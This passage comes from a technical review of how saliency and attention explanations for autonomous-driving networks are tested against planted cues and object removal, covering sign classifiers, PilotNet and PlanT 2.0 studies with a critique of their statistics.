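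The rear image $x_6$ no longer appears in the formula, so it can't influence the trajectory. The engineer can confirm the cut by swapping in a different rear image and checking that the planned trajectory is identical. If the planner also uses earlier frames, the engineer has to remove the rear features from those too. Training the planner with the cut in place avoids testing it on a constant it didn't receive during training.

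The correct score for every rear pixel is zero, and the formulas of the attribution methods predict what they will show:

- Input gradients and integrated gradients are zero, because $\partial f/\partial x_6 = 0$. Grad-CAM is also blank when applied to the rear encoder.
- Occlusion gives zero, and Kernel SHAP gives zero apart from sampling error.
- RISE gives each rear pixel roughly the average output over all masks, because the masks on the rear image have no effect on that output. If the average planned speed is 6 m/s, the rear pixels score about 6. Subtracting this average first brings them close to zero.
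- VisualBackProp, applied to the rear encoder, can still highlight every car behind the vehicle.
- Attention maps can give weight to the rear camera's tokens, although these now contain only constants.

All six maps should share one brightness scale, so that rescaling doesn't magnify tiny numerical errors in the rear map. The engineer can also copy a front image with a pedestrian into the rear camera's input. If a method highlights both pedestrians, it is responding to their appearance, since only the front one can affect the plan.

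Failing this test is clear evidence against a method, but passing it is only weak evidence for the method, because a gradient map is zero for the disconnected camera even if it ranks the objects in the other five cameras incorrectly. A car seen by both a rear and a side camera can still influence the plan through the side camera, so a bright patch there isn't necessarily an error.

A stricter approach is to write the whole network by hand. Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a 17-layer network with about 675,000 parameters so that it counts the pixels of certain colours and reports the most common one. Its building block detects a particular whole number $N$, such as the red value of a pixel:

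$$I_N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

where

$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

For whole numbers, $I_{>i}$ is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. When $N=5$ and $x=5$, the first term is 1 and the second is 0, so the detector outputs 1. When $x=4$ both terms are 0, and when $x=6$ both are 1, so the output is 0 in either case. Three such detectors recognise an RGB colour, and later layers add up the matching pixels. The relevant pixels are therefore all those in a coloured patch and none in the background.

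The researchers counted a method as failing if its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was below 0.5. Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline but passed with the true background colour. Occlusion also failed with the wrong baseline and passed with the right one. For integrated gradients, part of this improvement is automatic, because background pixels that match the baseline always score zero.

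DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, which would be a serious fault in a map for steering. Grad-CAM passed when the researchers considered only positive contributions and blurred the ground truth to allow for its coarse maps.

They also used the network to check the insertion and deletion scores, which add or delete pixels and measure the change in output. They made the network respond unpredictably to colours it wasn't designed to handle, much as a trained network may respond to unfamiliar images. The rank correlation between each score's ordering of the methods and the true ordering then fell, from 0.42 to 0.02 for insertion and from 0.61 to 0.47 for deletion. Removing objects from CARLA scenes could make results unreliable in the same way if the edited frames look unnatural.

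Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. Its detectors respond to exact colour values, whereas a trained driving network usually has to tolerate changes in light. A method that fails on this network isn't reliable for every network, but it might still work on a particular planner.

### Cues that interact

SMERF tests whether saliency maps still work when a network combines several cues. Kim and colleagues made black images of 64 by 64 pixels containing up to three white objects: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. They trained networks to follow seven labelling rules. In one simple rule, the label depends only on whether the large box is present, while in the complex rules it depends on several objects, sometimes because one object determines whether another matters.

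With the simple rules, most of the 10 leading methods the researchers tested put more than half their attribution mass on the right object, on average. The plain gradient, its smoothed version and guided backpropagation didn't. Half is a demanding threshold for a small object. The large box covers 2.4% of the image, so its pixels need about 40 times as much attribution as the rest on average, and faint noise across the image can make a method fall short. When the researchers added irrelevant objects without changing the rule, attribution mass moved from the relevant object to the new ones, which noise doesn't explain.

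Integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT only narrowly reached 0.5 on average with the complex rules, and Grad-CAM dropped further. Only one version of layer-wise relevance propagation succeeded for every combination of objects, and only on one rule. Integrated gradients highlighted essentially every object whatever the rule, so an engineer couldn't have told from its maps which rule a network followed.

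Driving involves many such combinations. A network might brake for a red light unless a green arrow is lit for the car's lane. On a frame without an arrow, the braking depends partly on the arrow's absence, and a map can't easily highlight an object that isn't there. The same difficulty arises in SMERF. Under one of its rules, the large box gives label 1 if the small box is present and label 0 if it isn't. Every method failed when only the large box was present, but the ground truth for that case lists only the large box, even though the small box's absence also affects the label. The missing box can't fully explain the failures, because every method also failed under that rule when both boxes were present.

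Kim and colleagues then replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. In the worst cases, every method scored far below 0.5, even with the simple rules. Kim and colleagues suggest treating SMERF scores as a rough upper limit on performance in more complicated real scenes, which seems reasonable for a busy street.

### Context in street scenes

Grid saliency, the method that Hoyer and colleagues introduced along with their digit images, explains semantic segmentation networks, which assign a class such as "road" or "rider" to every pixel. It searches for the smallest part of an object's surroundings that the network needs to keep its prediction. Let $R$ mark the object, $f_c$ be the score for class $c$ at each pixel, and $p(x,M)$ be the image with the object intact, the surroundings kept where the mask $M$ is 1, and a plain colour elsewhere. The method finds

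$$M^* = \arg\min_M\; \lambda\lVert M\rVert_1 + \frac{\lVert R\odot\max\big(f_c(x)-f_c(p(x,M)),0\big)\rVert_1}{\lVert R\rVert_1}$$

The first term keeps the mask small, with $\lambda$ setting its weight. The second penalises any loss of confidence in the object's class. If the network's confidence doesn't depend on the surroundings, the mask can be empty.

On the planted textures, grid saliency detected and located the bias more precisely than the plain gradient, the smoothed gradient or integrated gradients, all of which produced noisy maps. The same researchers designed both grid saliency and the benchmark, but the result makes sense because their method removes the surroundings and measures the effect, which comes close to the intervention that would establish the ground truth.

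They also applied it to Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. In one image, the map marks a motorbike as the context that lets the network label the person on it a rider. In another, the network correctly labels a cyclist's legs as a rider but calls the upper body a person. The bicycle is salient only for the legs, which suggests that the network failed to use it when labeling the upper body. This is a helpful clue for debugging, but it is weaker evidence than the digit tests because nobody planted the link between bicycles and riders.

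In a photograph from the COCO dataset, the network labels a cow on a road as a horse, and the map marks the surroundings as the cause. When the researchers removed the surroundings, the network labelled the cow correctly. The same check would be useful for the cyclist, though filling a street with a plain colour could affect the network's output in other ways. Testers of traffic-sign classifiers can avoid this problem by controlling the background when they create the images.

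### Testing the scores used when there is no planted cue

Most driving datasets have no planted cue, so engineers often have to judge maps with scores that don't need ground truth. Planted shapes can show which of these scores to trust. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) studied class attribution maps (CAMs), the family that includes Grad-CAM. They placed filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every class had the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds were new. They trained four networks and compared maps from 10 attribution methods with the true shapes.

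A popular score called Average Drop agreed least with the ground truth. It measures how much confidence the network loses when the parts of an image that the map leaves dark are covered, so a map that marks every pixel gets the best possible score because nothing is covered. ROAD, which compares the effects of altering the most and least important pixels, did better but considers only the pixels' order of importance. When the researchers changed the values in one map without changing the order, ROAD stayed at 0.71, while their own score, ARCC, fell from 0.83 to 0.63. ARCC combines ROAD with measures of how compact the map is and how stable it is when the method runs again on the masked image. It agreed best with the ground truth on the planted shapes and was about level with ROAD on a second synthetic dataset.

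The ground truth for the shapes is less certain than for a disconnected camera. Domeniconi and colleagues infer that the networks used the shapes because they classified about 99% of test images correctly. This is good evidence that the background pictures didn't determine the class, but a network could recognise a triangle from one corner, so it may not have used the whole shape. The background also isn't entirely irrelevant, because the network has to respond to what is inside the outline to tell an empty circle from a filled one.

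On ordinary photographs, the ARCC scores varied greatly between networks. DeepLIFT scored 0.54 on VGG11, a convolutional network, but 0.07 on Swin-Tiny, a transformer. RefineCAM, the researchers' method, multiplies maps from several layers to sharpen them. It raised the score of Grad-CAM++ from 0.37 to 0.51 on ResNet18 but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 on Swin-Tiny. ARCC gives higher scores to compact maps, which suits small shapes but may lower the score of a faithful map when a steering network uses a long stretch of lane line. Planting a long cue, such as a coloured kerb, would show whether this happens on driving scenes.

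## A traffic-sign study with controlled backgrounds

Engineers often treat a saliency map that is bright on the traffic sign as evidence of a good classifier. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a benchmark of sign classifiers, interprets Grad-CAM maps this way. It reports that strong networks highlight digits and symbols, while lightweight ones often highlight incomplete or peripheral regions. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, using the background as the planted cue. They rendered German signs against backgrounds that either matched the sign or were unrelated to it, trained networks on each version, and measured how much of the saliency map fell on the sign.

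### The six datasets

Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2024) built the rendering pipeline for an earlier dataset, *Synset Signset Germany*, which has 105,500 images and 211 sign classes. A generative network trained on more than 200 worn signs adds dirt, scratches and fading. Software then places each sign in a 3D scene with an environment map, a panoramic image that provides the background and the light.

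For the background study, the researchers chose 82 sign classes (25 circular, 25 triangular, 25 rectangular and seven of other shapes) and 140 environment maps, half urban and half natural. In the correlated datasets, each sign appears where German traffic rules make it most likely. A wildlife warning gets a natural background, a warning about children gets an urban one, and some signs can have either. In the uncorrelated datasets, the software picks each sign's background at random from all 140 maps.

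Each version has three levels of camera variation. In the frontal datasets, the camera always faces the sign directly. In the others, its sideways angle varies with a standard deviation of 13.3° (medium) or 26.6° (high), with smaller changes in pitch and roll. This makes six datasets, each with 500 training and 600 test images per class, or 541,200 images in total. The researchers trained three networks on each dataset: ConvNeXt-Small and ConvNeXt-Tiny, which are two sizes of a recent convolutional network, and the older ResNet50.

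The background is a weak cue by design. Whether it is urban or natural gives at most one bit of information, while picking one class out of 82 takes $\log_2 82 \approx 6.4$ bits. The background also can't distinguish similar signs that belong in the same surroundings, which is where extra information would be most useful to a classifier.

The background cue may also affect how the sign looks, because the environment map lights it. Thirteen of the urban environment maps show night scenes, compared with four of the natural ones, so in the correlated datasets a dark sign is more likely to be an urban one. A network could detect this from the brightness of the sign's pixels. A faithful saliency map would then highlight the sign even though the network was using information about the surroundings.

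### The pixel ratio

The pixel ratio is the share of a map's positive attribution that falls on the sign, whose outline the renderer supplies as a mask. It is the attribution mass from the planted-cue benchmarks, restricted to positive scores. The paper's definition divides by the sum of the absolute values of all attributions in the image, but its worked example divides by the sum of the positive ones only. If the positive scores add up to 6 on the sign and 2 on the background, and the negative scores add up to −2, the definition gives 6/10, or 0.60, and the worked example's method gives 6/8, or 0.75. The researchers probably used the worked example's method, since the earlier dataset paper also uses only positive attribution.

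The difference matters for both of the study's attribution methods. Kernel SHAP scores can be negative, and so can the study's Grad-CAM scores, because Captum, the software library used to compute them, keeps negative values by default. Anyone comparing a new network with the published ratios should compute both versions.

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used the same kind of ratio on rendered objects on a plain grey surface. They warn that such scores can mislead when a network may be using the background. Attribution to the background could be correct in the sign study, but it was an error in theirs because the grey surface contained no information.

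A ratio below 1 also doesn't have to mean that the network used the background. For Kernel SHAP, Sielemann and colleagues divided each image into 7 by 7 patches of 32 pixels, set missing patches to zero, and sampled 1,000 combinations. As Captum's *KernelShap* documentation explains, every pixel in a patch gets the same score. Take a square sign 128 pixels wide in the centre of a 224-pixel image. It fully covers nine patches, half covers 12, and covers a quarter of each of the four at its corners. If the network uses only the sign and all 25 patches score equally, the ratio is

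$$\frac{9 + 12\times\tfrac{1}{2} + 4\times\tfrac{1}{4}}{25} = 0.64$$

Many of the published ratios are close to this, although real signs differ in size and shape.

The mean ratio fell when the researchers tried grids of 14 by 14 and 28 by 28, even though smaller patches should reduce the problem. Noise may explain this. The finest grid has 784 patches, so if they still used 1,000 samples, the regression had little more than one sample per score. Noise spread over the whole image moves the ratio towards the share of the image that the sign covers.

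The sign's area could also explain why the mean ratio was highest for rectangular signs, lower for circular ones and lowest for triangular ones. For signs of equal width, a square covers more of the image than a circle, and a circle covers more than a triangle, so even a uniform map would produce this order.

### Correlated and uncorrelated training

The researchers computed every map on the same 16,400 images, the first 200 of each class in the correlated frontal test set. These are the mean pixel ratios:

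| Network | Camera variation in training | Kernel SHAP, uncorrelated | Kernel SHAP, correlated | Grad-CAM, uncorrelated | Grad-CAM, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | Frontal | 0.6589 | 0.6333 | 0.5466 | 0.5873 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | Medium | 0.6536 | 0.6326 | 0.6269 | 0.5881 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | High | 0.6437 | 0.6387 | 0.5609 | 0.5109 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Frontal | 0.6365 | 0.6191 | 0.8153 | 0.6869 |
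| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Medium | 0.6364 | 0.6247 | 0.8162 | 0.7008 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | High | 0.6426 | 0.6288 | 0.8440 | 0.7666 |
| ResNet50 | Frontal | 0.7418 | 0.7312 | 0.9185 | 0.9042 |
| ResNet50 | Medium | 0.7362 | 0.7303 | 0.9145 | 0.9201 |
| ResNet50 | High | 0.7374 | 0.7405 | 0.9202 | 0.9164 |

If correlated training makes a network rely more on the background, its ratio should be lower. The ratio was lower in eight of the nine comparisons with Kernel SHAP and seven of the nine with Grad-CAM. The average drop with Kernel SHAP was only 0.012.

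For ConvNeXt-Small with frontal training, correlated training lowered the ratio by 0.0256 according to Kernel SHAP but raised it by 0.0407 according to Grad-CAM. The networks and images were the same, so two engineers using different methods would have reached opposite conclusions.

Architecture affected the ratios much more than the planted correlation did. After uncorrelated frontal training, the Kernel SHAP ratio was 0.0829 higher for ResNet50 than for ConvNeXt-Small, more than three times the largest effect of the correlation. With Grad-CAM the same gap was 0.3719, while the largest effect of the correlation was 0.1284. If an assessor required a Kernel SHAP ratio of at least 0.7, the result would depend only on a network's architecture. Every ResNet50 would pass, including those trained on correlated backgrounds, and every ConvNeXt would fail, including those trained on uncorrelated ones.

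Sielemann and colleagues write that the ratio falls as the number of trainable parameters rises. The Grad-CAM figures fit this, but the Kernel SHAP figures don't, because the larger of the two ConvNeXt networks, ConvNeXt-Small, had the higher ratio in all six training conditions.

### One trained network per condition

The paper gives a 95% confidence interval for every mean, at most ±0.0035 for Kernel SHAP and ±0.0070 for Grad-CAM, and cites these narrow intervals as evidence that the trend is significant. But the intervals measure only variation between images, because each mean comes from a single trained network. The researchers trained two more networks per condition with different random seeds, but used them only for the accuracy results.

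If $\sigma_{\text{image}}$ is the standard deviation between images, $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ the standard deviation between training runs and $n$ the number of images, the variance of the difference between two networks' ratios is roughly

$$2\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{image}}^2}{n} + \sigma_{\text{run}}^2\right)$$

Using 16,400 images makes the first term tiny but doesn't reduce the second. If $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ were 0.01, the 95% range for the difference between two networks trained in exactly the same way would be about ±0.028, which is wider than the largest Kernel SHAP effect. The study doesn't measure $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, so it can't rule out a value this large.

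The Grad-CAM results suggest that the ratio could vary a lot between training runs. For ConvNeXt-Small with uncorrelated training, it rises from 0.5466 with frontal views to 0.6269 with medium camera variation, then falls to 0.5609 with high variation. Chance differences between runs seem at least as likely to explain this as any special effect medium variation might have.

The overall direction has better support than any single difference, because each of the nine comparisons used a separate pair of networks. If the correlation had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, at least eight of nine would come out in the expected direction, as they did for Kernel SHAP, about 2% of the time. At least seven of nine would do so, as they did for Grad-CAM, about 9% of the time. So the planted correlation probably lowered the Kernel SHAP ratio in general, but the evidence for its effect on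 any particular architecture is weak.

### How much the networks used the background

The researchers also measured accuracy on correlated and uncorrelated test sets, averaged over three training runs. These are the results for ConvNeXt-Small with frontal views after 100 passes through the training data:

| Training backgrounds | Accuracy on uncorrelated test set | Accuracy on correlated test set |
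|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 99.83% | 99.88% |
| Correlated | 99.80% | 99.89% |

The network trained on correlated backgrounds was 0.09 percentage points more accurate on the correlated test set than on the uncorrelated one. But the network trained on uncorrelated backgrounds was also 0.05 points more accurate on the correlated set, so those images seem to have been slightly easier. That leaves about 0.04 points for the learned background cue, or roughly 20 of the 49,200 test images. For every architecture and camera level, changing the training backgrounds changed accuracy on a given test set by less than 0.1 points.

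Backgrounds can matter far more than this. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ordinary photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Accuracy was 6 to 22 points lower with backgrounds from random classes than with backgrounds from the object's own class. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports a loss of about 12 to 16 points when natural context is removed.

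When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on images with random backgrounds, it was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on such images than a network trained on the originals. Its accuracy on backgrounds alone was about 15%, barely above the 11% expected from guessing. In two example images, its saliency maps highlighted more of the object. Two images are very little evidence about the maps, but the researchers had confirmed a large change in what the network used. The sign study compares many more maps, but the change in behaviour they should reflect is tiny.

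The networks may have used the background even though the accuracy differences were small. A correlated background might raise the correct class's lead over the next-highest class from 9 to 12. The classification would stay the same, but a faithful map of the class score should still show the change. With accuracy near 99.9%, few images are close enough to the decision boundary for such a change to alter the classification.

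Swapping the background behind the same sign and recording how the class score changes would settle this. The rendering pipeline makes this fairly easy because it can change only the environment map and keep the sign, its dirt and the camera angle fixed. To keep the lighting on the sign the same, the researchers could paste the original sign pixels over the new background. If the score hardly changed, a faithful map should put hardly any attribution on the changed part of the background. Sielemann and colleagues compared whole test sets instead, so they have no measurement of the cue's effect on a single image to compare with that image's map.

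Correlated training gave higher accuracy on the correlated test sets in every condition, and a permutation test on 54 pairs of results gave $p = 0.0001$. That p-value is too low because each training run contributed two results, one from the best epoch (pass through the data) and one from the 100th, so there are only 27 independent pairs of runs. The consistent direction is still good evidence of a small benefit.

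### Training on one sign shape

Restricting the task to one sign shape affected the ratio more than the background correlation did. The researchers trained separate networks on the circular, triangular and rectangular signs from the correlated medium-variation dataset, then tested each network on signs of the same shape. For ConvNeXt-Small, the Kernel SHAP ratio rose from 0.6466 to 0.6885 on circular signs, from 0.5825 to 0.6565 on triangular signs and from 0.7224 to 0.7528 on rectangular signs. For the other two architectures, the ratio rose by between 0.027 and 0.080.

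They suggest that when signs come in several shapes, the network uses a sign's outline to rule out classes. The outline is a contrast between the sign and its background, so the network needs some pixels from just outside the sign. When every sign is a triangle, the outline doesn't help tell the classes apart, and the network can rely on the symbol in the middle.

This is plausible, but the single-shape networks also had fewer classes to learn (25 instead of 82) and fewer training images (12,500 instead of 41,000). Either difference could also have affected the ratio. Training on 25 classes of mixed shapes, with the same number of images, would show how much of the increase comes from the shapes.

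### Realism and motion blur

The evidence that these images resemble real ones comes from the earlier dataset paper. Sielemann and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-Small on their synthetic signs and tested it on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a collection of real photographs with 43 classes. It scored 98.3% when trained on images from a slower ray-tracing renderer and 98.2% when trained on images from the faster renderer that the background study used. A network trained on the real photographs scored 99.9%, and one trained on CATERED, an older synthetic dataset, scored 76.4%.

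This is good evidence that the pipeline produces useful training images. But the gap between training on synthetic images and training on real ones is about 1.6 points, many times larger than the accuracy differences in the background study. An effect of 0.04 points could easily disappear or reverse on real roads. The comparison with real photographs also used a more varied dataset, with 327 environment maps and sometimes several signs on a pole. The researchers note that synthetic data must meet considerably higher requirements for testing than for training.

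The same paper used the pixel ratio in a robustness test in which a ResNet-18 trained on GTSRB classified synthetic signs with three levels of motion blur. The robustness score is a performance level that a series of statistical tests can certify with a chosen confidence.

| Motion blur | Pixel ratio (Kernel SHAP) | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Medium | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| High | 0.58 | 0.84 |

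At this stage the researchers assumed that a good explanation should mostly highlight the sign, so they took the falling ratio to mean that the explanations had got worse. But blur also smears the sign's colours beyond its outline. If the mask keeps the sharp outline, a network that uses the smeared edge gets a lower ratio even though it still relies on the sign. The ratio fell by 0.16, about six times the largest Kernel SHAP effect of the planted correlation, so an engineer should compare ratios only between images of similar quality.

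### Background attribution and faulty classifiers

In the later study, Sielemann and colleagues conclude that a network's use of the background isn't necessarily a fault. Whether it is acceptable depends on where the network will operate. On a country road, natural surroundings are a reasonable clue to a wildlife warning, and a network that uses them may do slightly better. The same network could misclassify a wildlife warning beside a busy city street. A network may also need the pixels around a sign to recognise its shape, which is useful anywhere.

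They also say that the ConvNeXt networks benefited from the correlation through higher attention to the background, but their evidence for this is weaker. Correlated training generally lowered the pixel ratio and slightly raised accuracy on correlated images, but the study doesn't show that the lower ratio caused the higher accuracy.

Whether or not that explanation is right, an engineer who chose the network with more attribution on the sign would have chosen the less accurate one. After uncorrelated training, ConvNeXt-Small reached 99.88% accuracy on the correlated frontal test set and ResNet50 reached 99.81%, but ResNet50 had a much higher pixel ratio with both Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM.

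## Moving and removing objects in driving scenes

A tester can't plant a cue in a network that someone else has already trained, but can still move or remove one object in the input, hold the rest of the scene fixed, and measure how much the output changes. Repeating this for every object gives a list of effects that can serve as ground truth for that frame. The tester then adds up the saliency map's scores inside each object's outline and checks whether the objects with the highest totals are also the ones whose removal changes the output most. The list has to include objects with low scores, because some of them may still affect the output.

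### Shifting the highlighted regions in PilotNet

In their 2017 paper on PilotNet, NVIDIA's camera-to-steering network, Bojarski and colleagues moved parts of the image instead of removing them. They computed the network's VisualBackProp maps, which come entirely from the convolutional layers, and used them to split each image's pixels into two classes. Class 1 held every pixel where the map exceeded a threshold, along with all pixels within 30 pixels of those, and Class 2 held the rest. They chose the 30-pixel margin by trial, to allow for the wide image area that each late-layer unit responds to.

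They then shifted only Class 1 sideways, then only Class 2, and finally the whole image. If the lane appears further to the left, the car should steer further left, so the whole-image shift shows how large a change to expect. Across 200 images, the median change in the inverse turning radius grew in proportion to the shift of Class 1 and was nearly as large as for the whole image. Shifting only Class 2 had a much smaller effect.

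This is good evidence that most of what PilotNet used lay somewhere in Class 1. Sliding one part of an image over another leaves seams, but both partial shifts leave them along the same boundary, so seams alone are unlikely to explain the difference. The 30-pixel margin is a bigger problem because it turns a 4-pixel lane line into a 64-pixel band, and the paper doesn't report how much of the image Class 1 covered. If Class 1 covered most of the road, almost any map that marks the road would pass the test. Shifting an equally large region chosen by an edge detector would have shown whether VisualBackProp did any better than the edge detector.

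A method that ignores the steering layers can pass this test. VisualBackProp gives the same map for two networks that differ only in their fully connected layers, even if one steers by the lane line and the other by a guardrail. If Class 1 includes both objects, shifting Class 1 moves them together and changes each network's steering by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. The map passes for both networks, although it can't show which object each one uses. Shifting the two objects separately would show this. If the steering changes by 2° when the whole image is shifted, 1.9° when only the guardrail is shifted and 0.1° when only the lane line is shifted, a map that marks both objects equally is wrong.

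### Early tests of attention maps

Kim and Canny (2017) used removal to clean up an attention map in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*. Their network converts each camera image into a 10 by 20 grid of feature vectors, multiplies each vector by an attention weight, and predicts the inverse turning radius. The weights reduced accuracy little, if at all. On driving data from the company Comma.ai, the mean steering error was 2.44° to 2.56° with attention and 2.54° for a similar network without it.

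They expected the attention maps to include regions that didn't affect the steering, because attention has to let through anything that might matter, such as a bush where a road sign often stands. To find the regions that did matter, they sampled 500 points from the attention map, with more points where attention was high, and grouped nearby points into clusters. They outlined each cluster, set the pixels inside to zero, and ran the network again. If the prediction didn't get noticeably worse, they deleted the cluster from the map. This removed 62% of the clusters on the Comma.ai data and 58% on a second dataset, so most of the bright regions in the original maps apparently had little influence on the steering.

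The exact percentages are less certain. The filter measures whether removing a region reduces accuracy, rather than whether it changes the output. Suppose the human driver steered 5°, the network steers 7° because of a shadow, and blacking out the shadow brings the network's prediction back to 5°. The shadow had a real effect, but removing it made the prediction better, so the filter would delete the shadow from the map. The filter also tests only regions that the attention map has already marked, so it can't add a cause that the map missed.

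Kim and Bansal (2020), in *Attentional Bottleneck*, worked with ChauffeurNet, a Waymo network that plans from a top-down drawing of the road, traffic lights and other road users. Ordinary attention gave vague maps that marked nearly everything of possible interest, and it made the planned positions less accurate. So they forced the attended information through a single short vector and gave the planner direct access to the road layout through a second branch. The maps became much sparser, and accuracy improved slightly. But the attention map doesn't cover information in the second branch, so road that looks dark in the map may still affect the plan.

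When Kim and Bansal removed the vehicles from one scene, the attention moved from the vehicles ahead to a stop sign. When they changed red traffic lights to green in another scene, the attention moved from the lights to the vehicles ahead. They took this as a sign that the model focuses on the right cues. The attention map does respond sensibly to these changes, but comparing maps doesn't measure how much each object affects the trajectory.

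Kim and Bansal also reported failures in which the map did not highlight the oncoming lanes at an intersection, where a driver should look before turning. They acknowledge that either the network had failed to use those lanes or the map had failed to show that it did. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by drawing a car in the oncoming lane and running the planner again. If the planned trajectory changed, the network was using that lane and the map should have highlighted it.

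### Removing objects from PlanT 2.0's input

*Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) compares attention with measured effects in more than 80,000 scenes. It uses PlanT 2.0, a transformer planner with 41.4 million parameters that receives a list of objects instead of camera images. Each entry gives the position, heading and class of one object, and further inputs describe the road layout, speed limit and route. Removing a car therefore means deleting its entry, without having to fill a hole in an image.

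The scenes come from two towns in CARLA, and a second simulator, SUMO, controls the traffic. In each scene, the researchers ran the planner on the full list and then once more for every object, with that object deleted. They recorded the change in planned speed, $\Delta v$, and the average distance between corresponding points on the two planned paths, which they call the average displacement error (ADE). The relevance of object $o$ is

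$$R_o = \max\left(\frac{\Delta v_o}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\; \frac{\mathrm{ADE}_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right)$$

and an object counts as relevant if $R_o$ is greater than 1. Taking the larger of the two ratios means that an object can qualify by changing either the speed or the path. A slow car ahead might cause braking on a road with one lane in each direction and a lane change on a wider one.

The two divisors are noise floors. PlanT 2.0 gives slightly different outputs when it receives the same objects in a different order, although the order has no meaning. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured these differences and set each floor at their 99th percentile.

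### The relevance threshold

Suppose that removing a van changes the planned speed by 3 m/s, removing a cyclist changes it by 1.9 m/s, and each removal moves the path by 0.3 metres on average. Then

$$R_{\text{van}} = \max\left(\frac{3}{2},\, \frac{0.3}{1.5}\right) = 1.5, \qquad R_{\text{cyclist}} = \max\left(\frac{1.9}{2},\, \frac{0.3}{1.5}\right) = 0.95$$

The van counts as relevant and the cyclist doesn't, but 1.9 m/s is nearly 7 km/h, or 3.8 metres of road over the two seconds that PlanT 2.0 plans ahead. An engineer would probably count that as an influence. The path threshold is just as coarse. If the planner moves its whole path one metre sideways to give a cyclist room, the ratio is only 0.67.

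A score below 1 therefore means that the effect was too small to separate from the noise, and the object may still have influenced the plan. The comparison with attention has the same problem. If an attention map marks the cyclist, the study counts this as a false alarm, although the map may be right.

The floor seems strict enough to keep out most accidental labels. On straight roads with a single lane in each direction, no scene had more than one relevant object, which would be unlikely if noise often pushed objects over the floor. A tester could lower the floor without admitting more noise by running each scene with 16 random object orders and averaging the outputs. This would reduce the noise by a factor of about four if the runs vary independently. The speed floor would then drop to roughly 0.5 m/s, and both the van and the cyclist would clear it easily. Comparing attention directly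 with the measured speed changes would avoid the need for a floor.

### Attention compared with measured relevance

PlanT 2.0 has eight layers with eight attention heads each, which gives 64 sets of attention weights. The researchers combined them in three common ways:

- **Last** averages the heads in the final layer and ignores the other layers.
- **Sum** adds the weights from every head in every layer.
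- **Rollout** averages the heads within each layer, adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the skip connections, and multiplies the layers together. Apart from rescaling, this is $(A^{(8)}+I)(A^{(7)}+I)\cdots(A^{(1)}+I)$, where $A^{(l)}$ is the average attention matrix of layer $l$.

An object's attention score is the total attention weight it receives from the outputs that control the car. These outputs are two future positions, which determine the speed, and 20 path points, which determine the steering.

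To decide which scores are high enough, the researchers rank the objects by score, highest first, and divide each score by the next one down. They cut the list at the first ratio above a threshold $\beta$ and count every object above the cut as relevant. For example, scores of 0.40, 0.36, 0.12 and 0.11 give ratios of 1.11, 3.0 and 1.09. The rule selects the first two objects with $\beta = 2$, but only the first with $\beta = 1.1$.

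Last had the lowest precision and recall at every threshold. Sum was better at finding relevant objects, because strong attention in a few heads is enough for a high score, while Rollout gave fewer false alarms. These are the results for Sum, in per cent, at the thresholds that gave it the best recall and the best precision:

| Measure | Straight road, single-lane | Straight road, multi-lane | Intersection, single-lane | Intersection, multi-lane |
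|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one relevant object ($\beta=1.1$) | 98.3 | 90.5 | 85.5 | 85.3 |
| Recall, two relevant objects ($\beta=1.1$) | No such scenes | 48.6 | 48.1 | 47.6 |
| Precision, one object selected ($\beta=2.0$) | 27.9 | 25.1 | 52.0 | 50.9 |
| Precision, two objects selected ($\beta=2.0$) | 25.8 | 18.5 | 49.4 | 47.3 |

The recall and precision rows use different thresholds, so an engineer couldn't get both results at once for the same road. Even so, in about three out of four cases where Sum selected a single object on a straight road, removing that object did not measurably change the plan.

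Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that PlanT 2.0 has learned to focus its attention on the vehicle directly ahead. The model was trained to imitate a rule-based driver that sets its speed by that vehicle. On a single-lane road, the vehicle ahead is the only one likely to matter, which explains the recall of 98.3%. But attention also selects a vehicle ahead that is moving as fast as the car or faster, even though it needn't affect the plan. In one scene, attention selects a car ahead that is already leaving the intersection and misses another that is crossing the planned path.

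The low recall in scenes with two relevant objects is harder to interpret. All three figures are just under 50%, the maximum for a rule that selects one object per scene. With $\beta = 1.1$, a 10% gap between the top two scores is enough to stop the selection at one object. The second relevant object may often have ranked second but been excluded by the cut-off rule. Checking how often the two relevant objects rank in the top two would show whether the low recall comes from the attention scores or the cut-off rule.

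Part of the difference between straight roads and intersections may also come from the scenes. When nothing in a scene is relevant, any selected object is a false alarm, and such scenes are probably more common on straight roads. Neither point makes the raw attention weights a good explanation, because even at intersections, where precision was near 50%, about half of the selected objects had no measurable effect.

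An earlier test of the original PlanT was more favourable to attention. As Lusvarghi and Gozalvez describe it, a rule-based driver controlled the car using only the object with the highest attention, and the test measured how well it avoided collisions. This shows whether that object matters for safety, but not whether PlanT's own plan depended on it.

### Agents that people consider irrelevant

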